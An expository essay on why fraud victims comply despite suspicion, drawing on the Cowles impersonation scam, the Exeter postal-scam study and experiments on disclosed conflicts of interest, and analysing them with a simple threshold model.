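# Why people comply with fraud and social engineering despite suspecting it

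## What it means to suspect a fraud and still comply

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into giving up money, access or information, rather than attacking the technology. Much ordinary fraud works this way, with the victim making the payment. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults. Six per cent said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, and in nearly half of the scams respondents described, the victim had personally sent the money. Public advice mostly aims to help people recognise scams. Deseret News lists warning signs from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, including pressure to act at once and instructions to pay in a particular way. Some victims pay even after noticing such signs and saying so.

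Charlotte Cowles, a financial advice columnist for *New York* magazine's The Cut, suspected a fraud and still complied in 2023. On 31 October, a caller claiming to work for Amazon told her that someone had stolen her identity. The caller passed her to a supposed FTC investigator, who passed her to "Michael", a supposed CIA agent. Michael told her to withdraw cash before the authorities froze her accounts. In *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box*, Cowles (2024) describes taping the money into a shoe box that evening and carrying it to the pavement outside her building, where a car pulled up three minutes later to collect it.

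She had doubted the story at least twice before she handed over the money. Before anyone mentioned money, it occurred to her that the whole thing might be made up, but Fox News quotes her as saying she "couldn't see the angle", since nobody had asked her to pay or to share her bank details. Later, walking home from the bank with $50,000, she became furious, asked for Michael and told him, "I don't even believe that you're a CIA agent." She thought no government agency would have such a protocol. Michael sent a photograph of a badge, and she gave up the cash. The argument appears in a long extract on NewsBusters, a media-criticism site, and the summary in Deseret News also places it between the withdrawal and the handover.

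Suspicion is a degree of belief, short of certainty, that a request is fraudulent, manipulative or improper. Compliance is doing what someone asks, whether or not one believes the reason given. Because suspicion comes in degrees, Cowles's behaviour was not contradictory. Someone who sees a 30% chance of fraud also sees a 70% chance that the request is honest, and can act on that chance while still aware of the risk. People do the same with smaller stakes when they pay a garage for a repair they half think is unnecessary. How much suspicion it takes to stop a person depends on what else is at stake.

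### The threshold rule

Suppose that complying with an honest request is worth B to a person and complying with a fraud costs L. Refusing costs s, the social cost of refusal: the discomfort, conflict or offence that comes with saying no, whether or not the request is honest. If the person puts the probability of fraud at p, complying is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and refusing is worth −s. Complying comes out ahead when

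(1 − p)B − pL > −s, that is, when p < (B + s) / (B + L).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the level of suspicion above which the person refuses. Take B = 10 and L = 90, in whatever units, and a person who is 30% suspicious:

| Setting | s | Threshold | Value of complying | Value of refusing | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In private | 0 | 10/100 = 10% | −20 | 0 | Refuse |
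| Face to face | 40 | 50/100 = 50% | −20 | −40 | Comply |

The person's opinion of the request is the same in both rows. In both, they can expect to lose by complying, but face to face they can expect to lose more by refusing. If s rises to 90, the threshold reaches 100%, and the person complies even when almost certain the request is fraudulent. A person with a low threshold treats more honest requests as fraudulent and loses B each time.

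Threats increase B. If refusing an honest request would bring some disaster, complying is worth at least the disaster avoided. Cowles later told CNN, in an interview that Fox News reported, that "none of it felt right," but the "tiny chance" that the callers were telling the truth frightened her enough to cooperate. If that chance was 5% and s = 0, paying makes sense when B is more than 19 times L, so for a loss of $50,000 the feared harm would have to be equivalent to more than $950,000. The callers had told her that her family was in danger, and they knew that her two-year-old son was playing in the next room. She wrote, in a passage that The Daily Beast quotes, that she would pay anything to protect him.

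The rule is a standard for judging decisions and does not describe how people make them. Hardly anyone on the phone with a stranger estimates p, and some people never form a view on whether they are being defrauded. For *The Psychology of Scams*, the British consumer organisation Which? commissioned interviews with 20 victims of authorised payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment personally. A woman called Susan was caring for her dying father when she received a message, apparently from her daughter, asking for £2,240 to repay a loan. She wondered what it was for but put the question off, thinking that she could not "delve into this right now", and sent the money without weighing the probability of fraud. She recognised the fraud only after a second request, for £3,100.

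The rule also risks being circular, because an observer can make any act of compliance look sensible by picking a large enough value of s. Used this way, the rule predicts nothing. It is useful only when someone changes what a person loses by refusing while keeping the request the same, as experiments on distrusted advice do.

### Four patterns

Cases of compliance despite doubt fall into roughly four patterns. The person may knowingly gamble, worry more about the consequences of refusing than about the suspected fraud, explain the doubt away before acting, or doubt that the harm is real. This working classification comes from none of the studies cited, and a single case often fits more than one pattern.

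People may knowingly gamble on a prize letter because the possible loss is small and the promised prize is large. In *Call to Claim your Prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues modelled a letter on 25 fraudulent ones that had worked on real victims, with an "activation number" to call for the winnings. They expected 5 to 10% of readers to show interest. Of 211 adults in their first experiment, 48.82% expressed some willingness to call. In the second experiment, with 291 people, some versions of the letter included a fee of $5 or $100, and 25.70% of participants were still willing. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that about 60% thought the letters were probably a scam but still saw a possible benefit, and compared such schemes to "unofficial lotteries". The threshold rule shows why someone with doubts might respond. If the loss is $5 and the prize is worth $1,000 after the fee, the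 threshold is 1,000/1,005, or about 99.5%, even without social pressure.

Those percentages alone are not enough to determine how many participants were both suspicious and willing to call. If the 60% and the 48.82% describe the same sample, at least about 9% must have been both, but with the 25.70% figure, the two groups need not overlap at all. In both experiments, participants who saw more risk were less willing to call, so suspicion did deter people. Participants also risked nothing by saying yes, because they knew they were taking part in a study, for which they received 50 cents.

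Some people who suspect a fraud comply because refusing would be painful, rather than because they hope to gain a prize. Kevin, a divorced man of 59 in the Which? interviews, met a woman online who shared all his tastes. He tested her on obscure 1980s bands, still had doubts, and finally asked her, "Is this genuine?" She told him he was making her cry. He felt very guilty, and later sent her £550 for a flight that she never took. Her reply made a question that might have protected him seem hurtful, so the penalty for doubting her was purely social. But Kevin also checked that her calls came from a Chicago number and ended up believing in the romance, so it is hard to say how much doubt he still had when he paid.

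That makes him partly an example of someone who explained away his doubt. Mark, another interviewee, is a clearer example. When he saw cheap tablets on an online marketplace, he first thought, "this is rubbish". Then he read the reviews, looked into the reviewers' lives, questioned the seller and found the business address on a map. After months of checking, his doubt had faded, and he paid £550 for an iPad that never arrived. People can also explain away doubt within minutes. One woman told Gallup that she hesitated when a fake vehicle-registration site asked for her bank details, then reminded herself that she had paid that way before and that this was the government's website. Another, whose caller claimed to be treating her missing cat, said that the answers to her questions gradually removed her doubt.

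In these cases, p has fallen below the threshold by the time the person pays, so paying is consistent with what they now believe. The evidence that changed their mind was faulty, and the fraudster supplied much of it. Making it easier to refuse would have done little to help Mark, because he no longer wanted to refuse.

Doubt that the harm is real lowers L, the loss a person expects. Unlike the gambler, who accepts a possible loss for the sake of a prize, this person may be fairly sure that the sender is a crook and still see nothing to lose. Yaniv Hanoch, one of Wood's co-authors, described the attitude in TUN's *Study Finds Which People Are Prone to Falling for Marketing Scams*: "what harm can be done by just responding to a letter?" The belief is usually wrong. Wood and colleagues explain that fraudsters put respondents' names on a "suckers list", which they buy and sell, and that people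 who take a small first step are easier to persuade to take a larger one.

Cowles's case could fit two of the patterns. In her remark about the tiny chance, she describes a doubt that stayed strong but was outweighed by the feared consequences of refusing. Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies coerced confessions, gave her a different explanation when she consulted him afterwards. Deseret News reports that he told her people who want compliance move the target in small steps away from what the target knows to be true, and that the callers "were altering the sense of reality". On his account, her doubt itself weakened. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what she believed at six o'clock that evening.

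### How anyone can know that a victim had doubts

Evidence that a person suspected a fraud comes from a record made before or while they complied, from their own later report, or from a researcher's inference based on what they did.

The strongest evidence that someone suspected a fraud as they complied is a record made at the time, which is rare outside experiments. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, ran a mock scam on 644 older adults and noted whether those who engaged with it showed scepticism. Of the participants, 16.4% engaged without showing any, and nearly three-quarters of that group gave away personal information. Many people, then, comply without visible doubt. But their silence is weak evidence of trust, because a person who finds it awkward to challenge an official may keep quiet for the same reason that they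 comply.

The order of questions in an experiment can matter too. Wood and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to call the number before asking them to rate the risk. Someone who has just said they would probably call has a motive to rate the risk low, to stay consistent. Some of the link between low perceived risk and willingness to call may therefore come from the choice influencing the belief.

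Inference is the weakest kind of evidence that someone suspected a fraud. Which? writes that part of Kevin's "rational mind" felt the romance might be too good to be true. That is the researchers' interpretation, although his question to the woman gives it some support. Hanoch's line about the harmless letter is also a researcher's guess at what participants were thinking. Checks are ambiguous as well. Mark says his began in open disbelief, but a careful buyer also looks up a seller he trusts.

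Victims mostly describe their doubts afterwards, when they know they were defrauded. Their accounts are therefore subject to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was and to remember their earlier judgement as closer to the truth. A victim who felt briefly uneasy during the scam may later remember having known all along. Cowles calls the scam "painfully obvious in retrospect", but her public statements do not entirely agree with one another. On CNN, she said that none of it had felt right. In the essay, as quoted by NewsBusters, she wrote that she was "oddly comforted" after handing over the box, when Michael promised her an appointment at the Social Security office. According to The Daily Beast, she texted her husband that she was in deep trouble while the supposed investigator was listing the crimes committed in her name. That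 message, written on the day of the scam, suggests that she believed what she was hearing.

Her outburst on the way home from the bank is more reliable evidence than the general statement about how things felt. It was a specific remark, made to another person at a known point in the day, and it drew a specific response. Hindsight can change the memory of a feeling more easily than it can invent an argument, although only the fraudsters witnessed this one.

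Shame affects which victims come forward. Cowles considered keeping the affair secret and feared for her professional reputation. InvestmentNews' *Financial fraud is rampant but most people can't spot it* reported an older survey of Americans in which 11% of respondents said they had lost money when interviewers named particular schemes, but only 4% admitted to being victims of fraud. Reports of scams rose considerably when researchers for PYMNTS's *The Impact of Financial Scams on Consumers’ Finances and Banking Habits* (2024) assured respondents that the survey was anonymous and free of judgement. The FINRA Foundation, a US investor-education body, warns that survey estimates may be too low because victims do not always acknowledge what happened.

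None of these surveys measured suspicion, and shame could make victims either more or less likely to report it. A victim who dreads looking gullible has a reason to stress that something felt wrong from the start, while one seeking a refund from a bank has a reason to leave out the doubt, because the bank might then call the payment careless.

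## Postal scam victims in the Exeter study of 2009

Psychologists at the University of Exeter studied which errors of judgement fraudsters try to provoke, and found that some victims had doubted an offer before paying for it. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then a British consumer-protection authority, commissioned the research. The OFT estimated that 3.2 million British adults fell for mass-marketed scams each year and lost £3.5 billion between them. The Exeter report, *The Psychology of Scams* (2009), is separate from the Which? report with the same main title. It deals largely with letters about prize draws, foreign lotteries, clairvoyants and miracle cures.

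| Part of the study | Material | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | 30 people, 25 of whom had lost money | Asked how they came to respond |
| Scam mailings | 583 letters, emails and web pages of ten types | Counted the words and ideas in them |
| Questionnaires | 219 usable replies from two samples | Compared victims with non-victims |
| Mock prize draw | 10,000 letters, 947 usable replies | Varied the letter and asked for readers' reactions |

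The interviewees came forward through media advertising, complaints to the authorities or the first questionnaire, and each received £50 for an interview of about an hour. About 97% of the scam mailings contained words stressing the size of the prize, and 98% contained words urging a small practical step, such as ringing a number or returning a form.

For the questionnaires, the researchers wrote to 300 members of a university volunteer panel and delivered forms to 1,000 households in Taunton and Yeovil. Only about one respondent in ten was a victim, so each comparison includes roughly a dozen victims. Victims agreed more than non-victims with most of the statements about why someone might respond, partly because of how the statements were worded. Someone who has never answered a scam can hardly agree with "I responded to the scam in order to feel better". The researchers accepted that non-victims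 could give only limited answers to such questions.

The mock prize draw came closest to a real scam, although for legal and ethical reasons it asked nobody for money. Half of the recipients (the "cold" condition) opened the envelope to find a letter from the university, with the mock scam enclosed. The other half (the "hot" condition) saw the scam first and found the explanation inside it. The cold half returned 422 usable questionnaires (8.4%) and the hot half returned 525 (10.5%). Since people were returning a questionnaire and not trying to claim a prize, the difference shows at most that a supposed win held their attention slightly better than a request for help with research. In both halves, people who had responded to a scam before scored about 3 out of 10 for interest in the offer, and everyone else scored about 1.

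### Victims "in two minds"

One man sent £12 to claim a prize of £5,800. He told the interviewer he did so "even though I know this is not going to happen", because £12 was a small risk compared with the prize. Another interviewee, after many disappointments, threw most such letters away, but tried one if it looked different, while telling herself, "it's only rubbish again". A third knew that emails offering work from home were scams, but still paid £17.50 for instructions that turned out to describe a kind of pyramid scheme.

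Others deliberately avoided hearing their doubts confirmed. One woman did not tell her husband, who she thought would call her a "damn fool", and said she did not want him "sticking his oar in". The Exeter researchers report that many victims had kept the decision private. On the questionnaire delivered in Taunton and Yeovil, victims and near-victims also agreed more than other people that discussing the offer would have felt uncomfortable.

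The researchers saw this secrecy as almost a sign that victims knew, in some part of their minds, that they were being unwise. But several of the bogus lottery letters included instructions to keep the news from friends and family, supposedly to prevent someone else from claiming the money. A victim who fully believed such a letter would also have kept quiet.

One man believed he might have won a Spanish lottery. When he asked the callers why a winner should have to pay anything, they told him that the rule applied only to people living outside Spain. He paid about £780. He also consulted his sons and the Spanish embassy, who all told him it was a scam, but he made two further payments and lost more than £5,000 in all. According to the researchers, he had doubts all along. His own memory is not the only record of those doubts, because he had voiced them to his sons and the embassy.

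Most of the other evidence consists of what victims said afterwards, and hindsight bias affects all of it. The interviewer's question list also included "Did you have any doubts at the time?", which encourages a person who now feels foolish to remember some. But one man who bought worthless shares in an alternative-fuel business said he did not think he had doubts, because he had worked in the industry for years. The researchers do not say how many of the 25 had been suspicious, so the interviews show that some victims were, but not how common this is.

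The interviewees had answered an advertisement for scam victims, which could bias the findings in either direction. Someone who lost £12 on a long shot and didn't much mind had little reason to respond, and neither did someone who still expected the prize to arrive.

### Twelve pounds for £5,800

For the man with the £12, paying was a long-odds gamble, and the researchers recognised the same attitude in other interviews. The arithmetic is simple. If q is the chance that the prize is real, paying is worth 5,800q − 12 pounds on average. That comes to zero when

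q = 12 / 5,800 ≈ 0.2%, or about 1 in 483.

A person who cares only about the average result could therefore be 99.7% sure that the letter was fraudulent and still pay, because paying £12 would return £17.40 on average. They would refuse only if they were more than about 99.8% sure, so a warning that raised their suspicion from 80% to 95% would not stop them from paying.

The researchers point out that a scam, unlike a genuine lottery, has no real prize, so q is zero and the £12 buys nothing. Some of the prize-draw companies did run a draw with a very small chance of winning, but the small print allowed people to enter free, so paying the fee didn't improve their chance.

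A reader cannot be certain of this and might reasonably allow for error. But people have no intuitive sense of the difference between a chance of 1 in 300 and a chance of 1 in 300,000, and the decision to pay depends on it. The fraudster can also raise the promised prize at no cost. One sweepstake letter in the collection mentioned £1,125,000. For a prize that size, a £12 fee breaks even at a chance of about 1 in 94,000. Anyone who keeps q fixed as the prize grows will end up paying whoever promises the most. A sensible reader would lower q as the prize rises, because strangers rarely give away a million pounds.

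The fee is also seldom all that a victim pays. One woman, whose mother had died and whose pension had gone wrong, sent a clairvoyant £20 and was then asked for £30 and then £40. The researchers cite earlier OFT work in which a victim had a 30% chance of falling for another scam within a year. GASA's *State of Scams in New Zealand* (2025), based on a survey of 1,000 adults, put the average at 2.3 scams per victim. If answering the first letter leads on average to £500 of payments, the chance of winning needed to break even on a £5,800 prize rises from 0.2% to 8.6%. At £5,000, roughly what the lottery victim lost, it is 86%, so the gamble looks good only to someone who expects no further demands.

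The researchers wanted public campaigns to stress that nobody ever wins against a scammer, which addresses the mistake directly. They also suggested telling people that if they think an offer might be a scam, it almost certainly is. Their interviews cannot support that claim, because every offer the victims described was fraudulent and so every suspicion was bound to be correct. To find out how often suspicion is right, researchers would have to include honest offers and count the false alarms.

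### Strong desires and careful reading

Another explanation, visceral influence, involves little calculation. It is the effect of strong drives and emotions, such as greed, fear, pain or the wish to be loved, on a person's decisions. The economist George Loewenstein described it in general terms in 1996, and the marketing researchers Langenderfer and Shimp applied it to scams in 2001. In their account, a letter first arouses a powerful want. The reader then focuses on the promised reward and gives less attention to details that would reveal the fraud. Self-control also weakens, so the reader may pay despite noticing a warning.

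Missing the warning signs and losing self-control are different failures. Much of the Exeter study's discussion of visceral influence concerns people who never notice the signs and so have no suspicion to overcome. Only the loss of self-control could explain why someone sees the danger and still pays. This fits the account of one interviewee who was "definitely" not going to respond at first and blamed the change of mind on "pure desperation".

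The mock prize draw tested the idea by including wording meant to arouse such feelings in only some of the letters. The results were inconsistent. In the hot condition, emotional wording raised interest from 0.86 to 1.51 out of 10 when the letter looked official, but made no reliable difference when it did not. The pattern was roughly reversed in the cold condition, where emotional wording raised interest only when the letter did not look official. The researchers suspected that the two kinds of cue interact in ways that fraudsters discover by trial and error. The effects were all small, however, and it is just as possible that they were partly due to chance.

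Victims reported having thought more about the offer than non-victims did, which is not what we would expect if strong feelings simply stopped people from thinking. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggested that non-victims often bin such letters unread, whereas victims get drawn in. One victim of a prize-draw letter described reading it repeatedly, looking for a catch in the wording, before deciding that it must mean what it said.

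The result is weak, though. The questionnaires measured effort with only three or four statements about the respondents' own habits, and in the panel sample the difference between victims and non-victims narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant in the Taunton and Yeovil sample, but people's answers to the separate statements were barely consistent with each other, scoring 0.37 where the researchers normally required 0.65. Victims may think harder, but nobody checked what they were thinking about, and rereading a letter gives no protection when the letter is the only evidence.

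### Money already gone

Sunk cost is money or effort that people have already spent and cannot recover, but still let influence their decisions. The usual advice is to ignore it and weigh only future gains and losses. The researchers quote several victims who said they had thrown good money after bad, and interpret the lottery victim's later payments in the same way.

The man with the £12 probably also appears under sunk cost, where the Exeter researchers quote an interviewee who said of some earlier spending that there was "no way I could get that back", so he was going to "go ahead and send the twelve quid". The same words occur in the remark about a small risk, so the two quotations look like halves of one sentence. If they are, the man gave both reasons at once, and the best example of a calculated gamble is also an example of sunk cost.

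It is hard to tell whether victims keep paying because of sunk cost, since continuing to pay is sometimes reasonable. One man spent £10 on a premium-rate call to learn that he had won an MP3 player, then paid about £2 more for delivery. The researchers admitted that paying for delivery was sensible if he thought the player was worth more than £2, whatever the call had cost. They still preferred to classify it as sunk cost because they thought people rarely reason so well.

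The lottery victim's later payments could likewise have been fresh gambles on an enormous prize, or the first payment may have changed what he wanted to believe. Another victim's wife said the scam had raised her husband's hopes so high that he was afraid of seeing them dashed. A proper test would ask two groups for the same sum, one as a first payment and the other after an earlier loss, and compare how often they paid. The Exeter study contains no such comparison. The researchers found what they called sunk-cost language in 64% of the mailings, but they defined it as words about losing something by failing to act. That definition includes warnings about losing an imaginary prize, which involve no sunk cost if the reader has paid nothing.

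### One gambler or two selves

The researchers thought the victims' inner conflict pointed to "multiple self" models of decision-making. In the best-known version, by the economists Thaler and Shefrin, a person is part far-sighted planner and part impulsive doer. A victim would then half know that the offer is a fraud and arrange things so that this knowledge cannot interfere, for example by not telling a sceptical husband.

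Someone who strongly suspects a scam can still gamble a small stake on it without self-deception, and that seems enough to explain payments of £12 or £17.50. It is harder to explain why a gambler would avoid advice. Good information about the odds can only help someone who is able to ignore it, so a pure gambler ought to have asked her husband what he thought. But asking him risked ridicule and an argument, and plenty of people hide a bet from a disapproving spouse without deceiving themselves about the odds.

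Some victims may also have been paying for hope. "That amount of money gives you dreams," one of them said, adding that you do not want anyone to take them away. Another worried that he would never know, and would later ask himself, "should I have had that money?" If £12 buys a few weeks of hope, or lets someone stop wondering, then paying has some value even when the prize is almost certainly false. Victims would lose that value if they told a well-informed relative, which would explain their secrecy without assuming a second self, although it also makes the payment rather different from a bet.

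If people treat scams as a gamble, a larger prize should also interest them more. In the cold condition, readers were slightly more interested in the larger prize, with an average score of 1.35 against 1.06 for the smaller one, and the effect came mostly from people who had responded to scams before. In the hot condition, the size of the prize had no overall effect. The researchers trusted the hot results more, which would suggest that the gamble is partly how people explain scams on reflection, and less what motivates them as they open the envelope. The evidence is thin, because hot readers also filled in the questionnaire after learning that the letter was fake. The scale measured feelings such as the "kick" they got from the thought of winning, not whether they would have paid.

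The lottery victim does not fit either account well. He asked for the truth twice and got a clear answer both times, so he was not hiding from it, and £5,000 was not a small stake. Fear of losing the dream, or the £780, would explain his behaviour better than the odds do. The idea of two selves could be stretched to cover him, but it could just as easily cover a victim who avoided advice, so it explains little about either.

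### Later interviews and surveys

The Exeter interviews included hardly anyone who had seen through a scam, so they could not show what victims did differently. Researchers for the FINRA Foundation (2021) interviewed 17 Americans approached by fraudsters, ten of whom lost money. They concluded that four sets of beliefs, which they called mental frames, separated those who lost money from those who did not. People seemed more at risk if they thought that authorities hold power over the individual, that wealth comes from random opportunities, that not knowing an answer is shameful, or that the world is just. Two of these beliefs could explain why people don't voice their doubts, since someone who fears punishment by an official or is ashamed to ask a stupid question may keep quiet and pay.

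DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) did not confirm those two in a larger study, *Exposed to Scams*. They surveyed 3,087 American adults, 19% of whom had lost money to a scam in the previous year, and found no link between losses and beliefs about obeying authority. They had dropped their measure of beliefs about intelligence after it showed no link in a pilot. People who saw wealth as a contest with winners and losers were more likely to report losses. Of the quarter who held this belief most strongly, 25% had lost money, against 14% of the quarter who held it least. Believing in a just world made no difference, but people who strongly believed the world to be unfair were more likely to be victims. The researchers acknowledge that being defrauded could easily produce that belief.

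Only one of the four ideas drawn from 17 interviews held up in its original form. The themes in the Exeter interviews deserve similar caution because they come from 25 victims and almost no comparison group. DeLiema and colleagues also suggest that people who dislike uncertainty may notice a warning sign and explain it away. That is a plausible account of how suspicion fades, but they offer it only as an interpretation of the link between beliefs and losses.

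A larger British survey bears more directly on doubt. In *It's All Over but the Crying*, Modic and Anderson (2015) analysed answers from 6,609 people, most of them well-educated men, who had followed a link from a BBC article about fraud. Respondents reported whether they had found each of ten kinds of online scam plausible, responded to it or lost anything by it. The fake lottery email seemed plausible to 78 people, but 172 responded to it. If the 78 include everyone who believed the email, at least 94 people answered a message that they did not find plausible. Modic and Anderson suggest that unrealistic optimism or an illusion of control may explain such responses.

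But people can respond to a scam without paying. The lottery email caused losses for 78 people, the same number that had found it plausible. In all ten categories, the number who lost something was no higher than the number who had believed the offer. The totals are therefore compatible with doubters often replying out of curiosity and only believers losing anything. They are equally compatible with the Exeter study's account, because Modic and Anderson do not report how many people were in both groups.

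These surveys all asked people to look back, often over months. The Exeter mailing had the advantage that people described their reaction to a letter they had just read. One of the statements they rated was "I was very doubtful about the content of the letter". In the analysis, doubt belonged to a separate group of reactions from attraction, along with finding the letter unreliable or boring, and the correlation between the two groups was only −0.26. Scepticism therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in how attractive readers found the offer. The correlation may be weak partly because most people reported very little attraction, which left less variation to explain. Still, the same reader could evidently feel both doubt and attraction minutes after opening the envelope, before any loss had affected their memory of it.

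## Advice people distrust and follow anyway

Refusing a person who is waiting for an answer is harder than throwing away a prize letter, which offends nobody. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, tested how much this matters when an adviser has a conflict of interest, meaning that the adviser gains if the client chooses one option over another. The usual remedy is to make the adviser disclose the conflict so that the client can discount the advice. Four of their six experiments compared disclosure with silence, and in all four, people trusted the advice less after a disclosure but followed it more often.

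### A stranger recommends the worse lottery

For the first experiment, posters promising prizes drew 240 adults to a research truck parked in Pittsburgh. The researchers made half of them advisers and half choosers, and paired each adviser with a stranger. Every pair went through the same steps:

1. Inside the truck, the adviser read the prizes for two lotteries, A and B, in which one roll of a die decides the prize. A was better: its top prize was a $20 Amazon voucher, while B offered nothing worth more than $5. In a pilot, 98% of 49 people preferred A.
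2. Before meeting the chooser, the adviser circled a recommendation on a form and wrote a reason for it.
3. The adviser came out and handed over the form, which also listed all the prizes.
4. The chooser circled A or B while the adviser watched.
5. The researchers separated the two. The chooser answered questions about the adviser, rolled the die and left with the prize.

Some advisers earned a roll of their own whichever die the chooser took. Of these advisers, 93% recommended die A, and 93% of their choosers took it. The other advisers earned a roll only if the chooser took die B, and most of them recommended B. The researchers told some of these advisers not to mention their interest. The rest had to copy out a statement that ended, "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

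The share of choosers who took B rose from 42% when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict of interest to 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Yet disclosure made choosers less inclined to agree that the adviser had put the choosers' interests first. Among those advised to take B, average agreement fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Choosers still rated A's prizes as more attractive, so the adviser had not talked them into liking B.

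An average of 2.86 is just below the midpoint, so many choosers were probably unsure of the adviser rather than convinced of bad faith. But they could judge the advice by reading the list of prizes. Excluding the sweets and drinks, a roll of A was worth $5 on average and a roll of B was worth $2.50. In the threshold rule, p was close to 100% for a chooser who saw this, so taking B made sense only if refusing felt worse than losing $2.50.

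Choosing B might also have been an act of kindness. If the chooser took B, the adviser could roll for either set of prizes, so a chooser could give up $2.50 to give a stranger a roll worth $5. Some people would gladly do that without any pressure.

The second experiment used 62 pairs, mostly students in North Carolina. The top prize was a $50 voucher, and taking B cost about $5 on average. Only 30% of choosers took B when the adviser kept quiet, but 75% still did after a disclosure, so doubling the loss did not visibly weaken the effect. But $5 is very little compared with what Cowles or the lottery victim in the Exeter study lost. Sah and colleagues cite studies of similar games in which people behaved much the same when the stakes rose tenfold, and one in which higher stakes did change behaviour.

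### Changing who disclosed, who knew and who was watching

The later experiments varied how choosers learned of the conflict and who saw them choose. The adviser stood to gain the same amount regardless, so neither change should have mattered if choosers were simply being kind. The table gives the percentage of choosers who took the worse lottery.

| Experiment | Condition | All choosers | Choosers advised to take B |
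| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Adviser silent | 42% | 53% |
| 1 | Adviser disclosed | 76% | 81% |
| 2 | Adviser silent | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | Adviser disclosed | 75% | 82% |
| 3 | Third party disclosed | 53% | 52% |
| 3 | Adviser disclosed | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | Third party disclosed, adviser unaware | 43% | 47% |
| 4 | Third party disclosed, adviser aware | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | Adviser disclosed | 77% | 92% |
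| 5 | Adviser silent, choice made in private | 12% | 15% |
| 5 | Adviser disclosed, choice made in private | 42% | 59% |
| 5 | Adviser disclosed, choice made in front of adviser | 71% | 88% |
| 5 | The same choosers after reconsidering alone | 41% | 50% |
| 6 | Adviser silent | 55% | 64% |
| 6 | Adviser disclosed | 82% | 87% |

Sah and colleagues mostly emphasise the last column, which leaves out choosers whose adviser honestly recommended A. That is the natural group to look at, but the groups in that column are no longer purely random, because advisers made their recommendations after being assigned to a condition. In the private part of experiment 5, for example, 79% of silent advisers recommended B, against 58% of those who disclosed. The column for all choosers avoids this problem. Its percentages are mostly lower, but the differences between conditions run in the same direction.

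In experiment 3, some choosers learned of the conflict from a note on the back of their own instructions. They trusted the adviser about as much as choosers who heard it from the adviser, but far fewer of them complied. The note included a request not to mention what they knew, which they could have read as a hint to ignore the advice. If they had, they should also have trusted the adviser less, but they did not. However, they could not tell whether the adviser knew about the note.

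Experiment 4 removed that ambiguity. Among choosers advised to take B, 92% complied when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. Among those who read about it in a note instead, 72% complied when they knew the adviser was aware that they had read it, and 47% when they knew the adviser was unaware. Trust was about equal in all three groups, so differences in suspicion cannot explain the results. Sah and colleagues suggest that taking A looks like a matter of taste if the adviser doesn't know that the chooser has learned of the conflict, but like unwillingness to help if both of them know.

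The choosers' own accounts only partly support this. Those who heard the disclosure from the adviser reported the most pressure, but the two groups that read a note reported almost the same pressure as each other, despite the gap between 72% and 47%. The groups were also small, with 26 to 36 people in each. The researchers asked about pressure after the choice, when people who had just given up the better lottery had a motive to say they had wanted to help, so the choices are better evidence than the accounts.

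In experiment 5, the adviser stood to gain a $5 voucher, which the researchers would email some days later. Some choosers decided in front of the adviser, then had a chance to change their minds after the adviser left. Among those who had been told about the voucher and advised to take B, 88% chose B at first, but only 50% stuck with it when alone. When the adviser had not disclosed the voucher, nobody changed their mind. Kindness cannot explain the difference, because switching to A cost the adviser the voucher whether or not the adviser was present.

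The choosers had known from the start that they could revise the decision, so agreeing in public did not commit them. That may have raised the 88% figure. Disclosure still had an effect in private. Among people who decided alone from the beginning, 59% took B after a disclosure and 15% without one. Some of them may have been truly generous, and others may still have felt uneasy because the adviser would learn the result if no voucher arrived.

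The choosers in these five experiments knew as much about the prizes as the advisers did, which is rare in real life. In experiment 6, a roll of six won a mystery gift, and only the adviser knew that it was one Twix bar in A and two in B. Even without disclosure, compliance was higher than in the earlier experiments, presumably because the adviser now knew something useful. Disclosure still raised compliance from 64% to 87%, while average trust dropped from 3.43 to 2.47.

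Sah and colleagues concluded that clients should learn of an adviser's conflict of interest from someone else, make their decision away from the adviser, and have an impersonal way to say no. These measures don't require making clients more suspicious.

### Disappointing an adviser or insulting one

Refusing might be uncomfortable here for at least two reasons. Sah and colleagues called one the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. An adviser who admits to gaining from B is also, in effect, asking for a favour. People who would cross the street to avoid a beggar may give money once asked, and a chooser may likewise not want to deny the adviser a prize.

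The other reason is insinuation anxiety, the worry that an adviser will take refusal as a sign of distrust. If a patient declines to join a clinical trial that a doctor recommends, the doctor might assume the patient is wary of a new drug. But if the doctor has just mentioned getting a fee for every patient referred, declining can seem like an accusation of corruption.

Which of the two matters more depends on what people expect of the adviser. It isn't insulting to assume that a used-car dealer wants a sale, although a customer might feel sorry for a dealer who needs the sale to keep a job. Turning down a car that a close friend calls a bargain is more awkward, because it can insinuate distrust. In the lottery experiments the advice was plainly selfish, so rejecting it insinuated only what both people already knew. The same three researchers therefore ran four more experiments, published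 in 2018, with advisers people would expect to be on their side.

In three of them, participants imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor. Some heard the doctor disclose a personal interest in the recommended treatment and others did not. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, their trust, how likely they were to follow the advice, and how much they worried that the doctor would think they suspected bias.

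| What the doctor disclosed | Participants in the experiment | Trust | Insinuation anxiety | Likelihood of following the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fee for referring the patient to a trial | 112 | 4.02 → 3.68 | 2.41 → 3.13 | 3.48 → 3.30 |
| A payment linked to the procedure | 785 | 3.91 → 3.41 | 2.28 → 2.73 | 3.73 → 3.14 |
| A strong career interest in filling the trial | 485 | 3.63 → 3.17 | 1.98 → 2.37 | 3.01 → 2.51 |

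In all three experiments, disclosure made participants more anxious about refusing but did not make them more willing to comply. Willingness fell slightly in the first experiment, which could have been chance, and clearly in the other two. The researchers explain this by saying that distrust makes people less willing to comply while anxiety makes them more willing, and that people listening to a recording underestimate how awkward it would be to refuse a real doctor. That is plausible, but the experiments show only that people feel this anxiety, not that it makes them comply.

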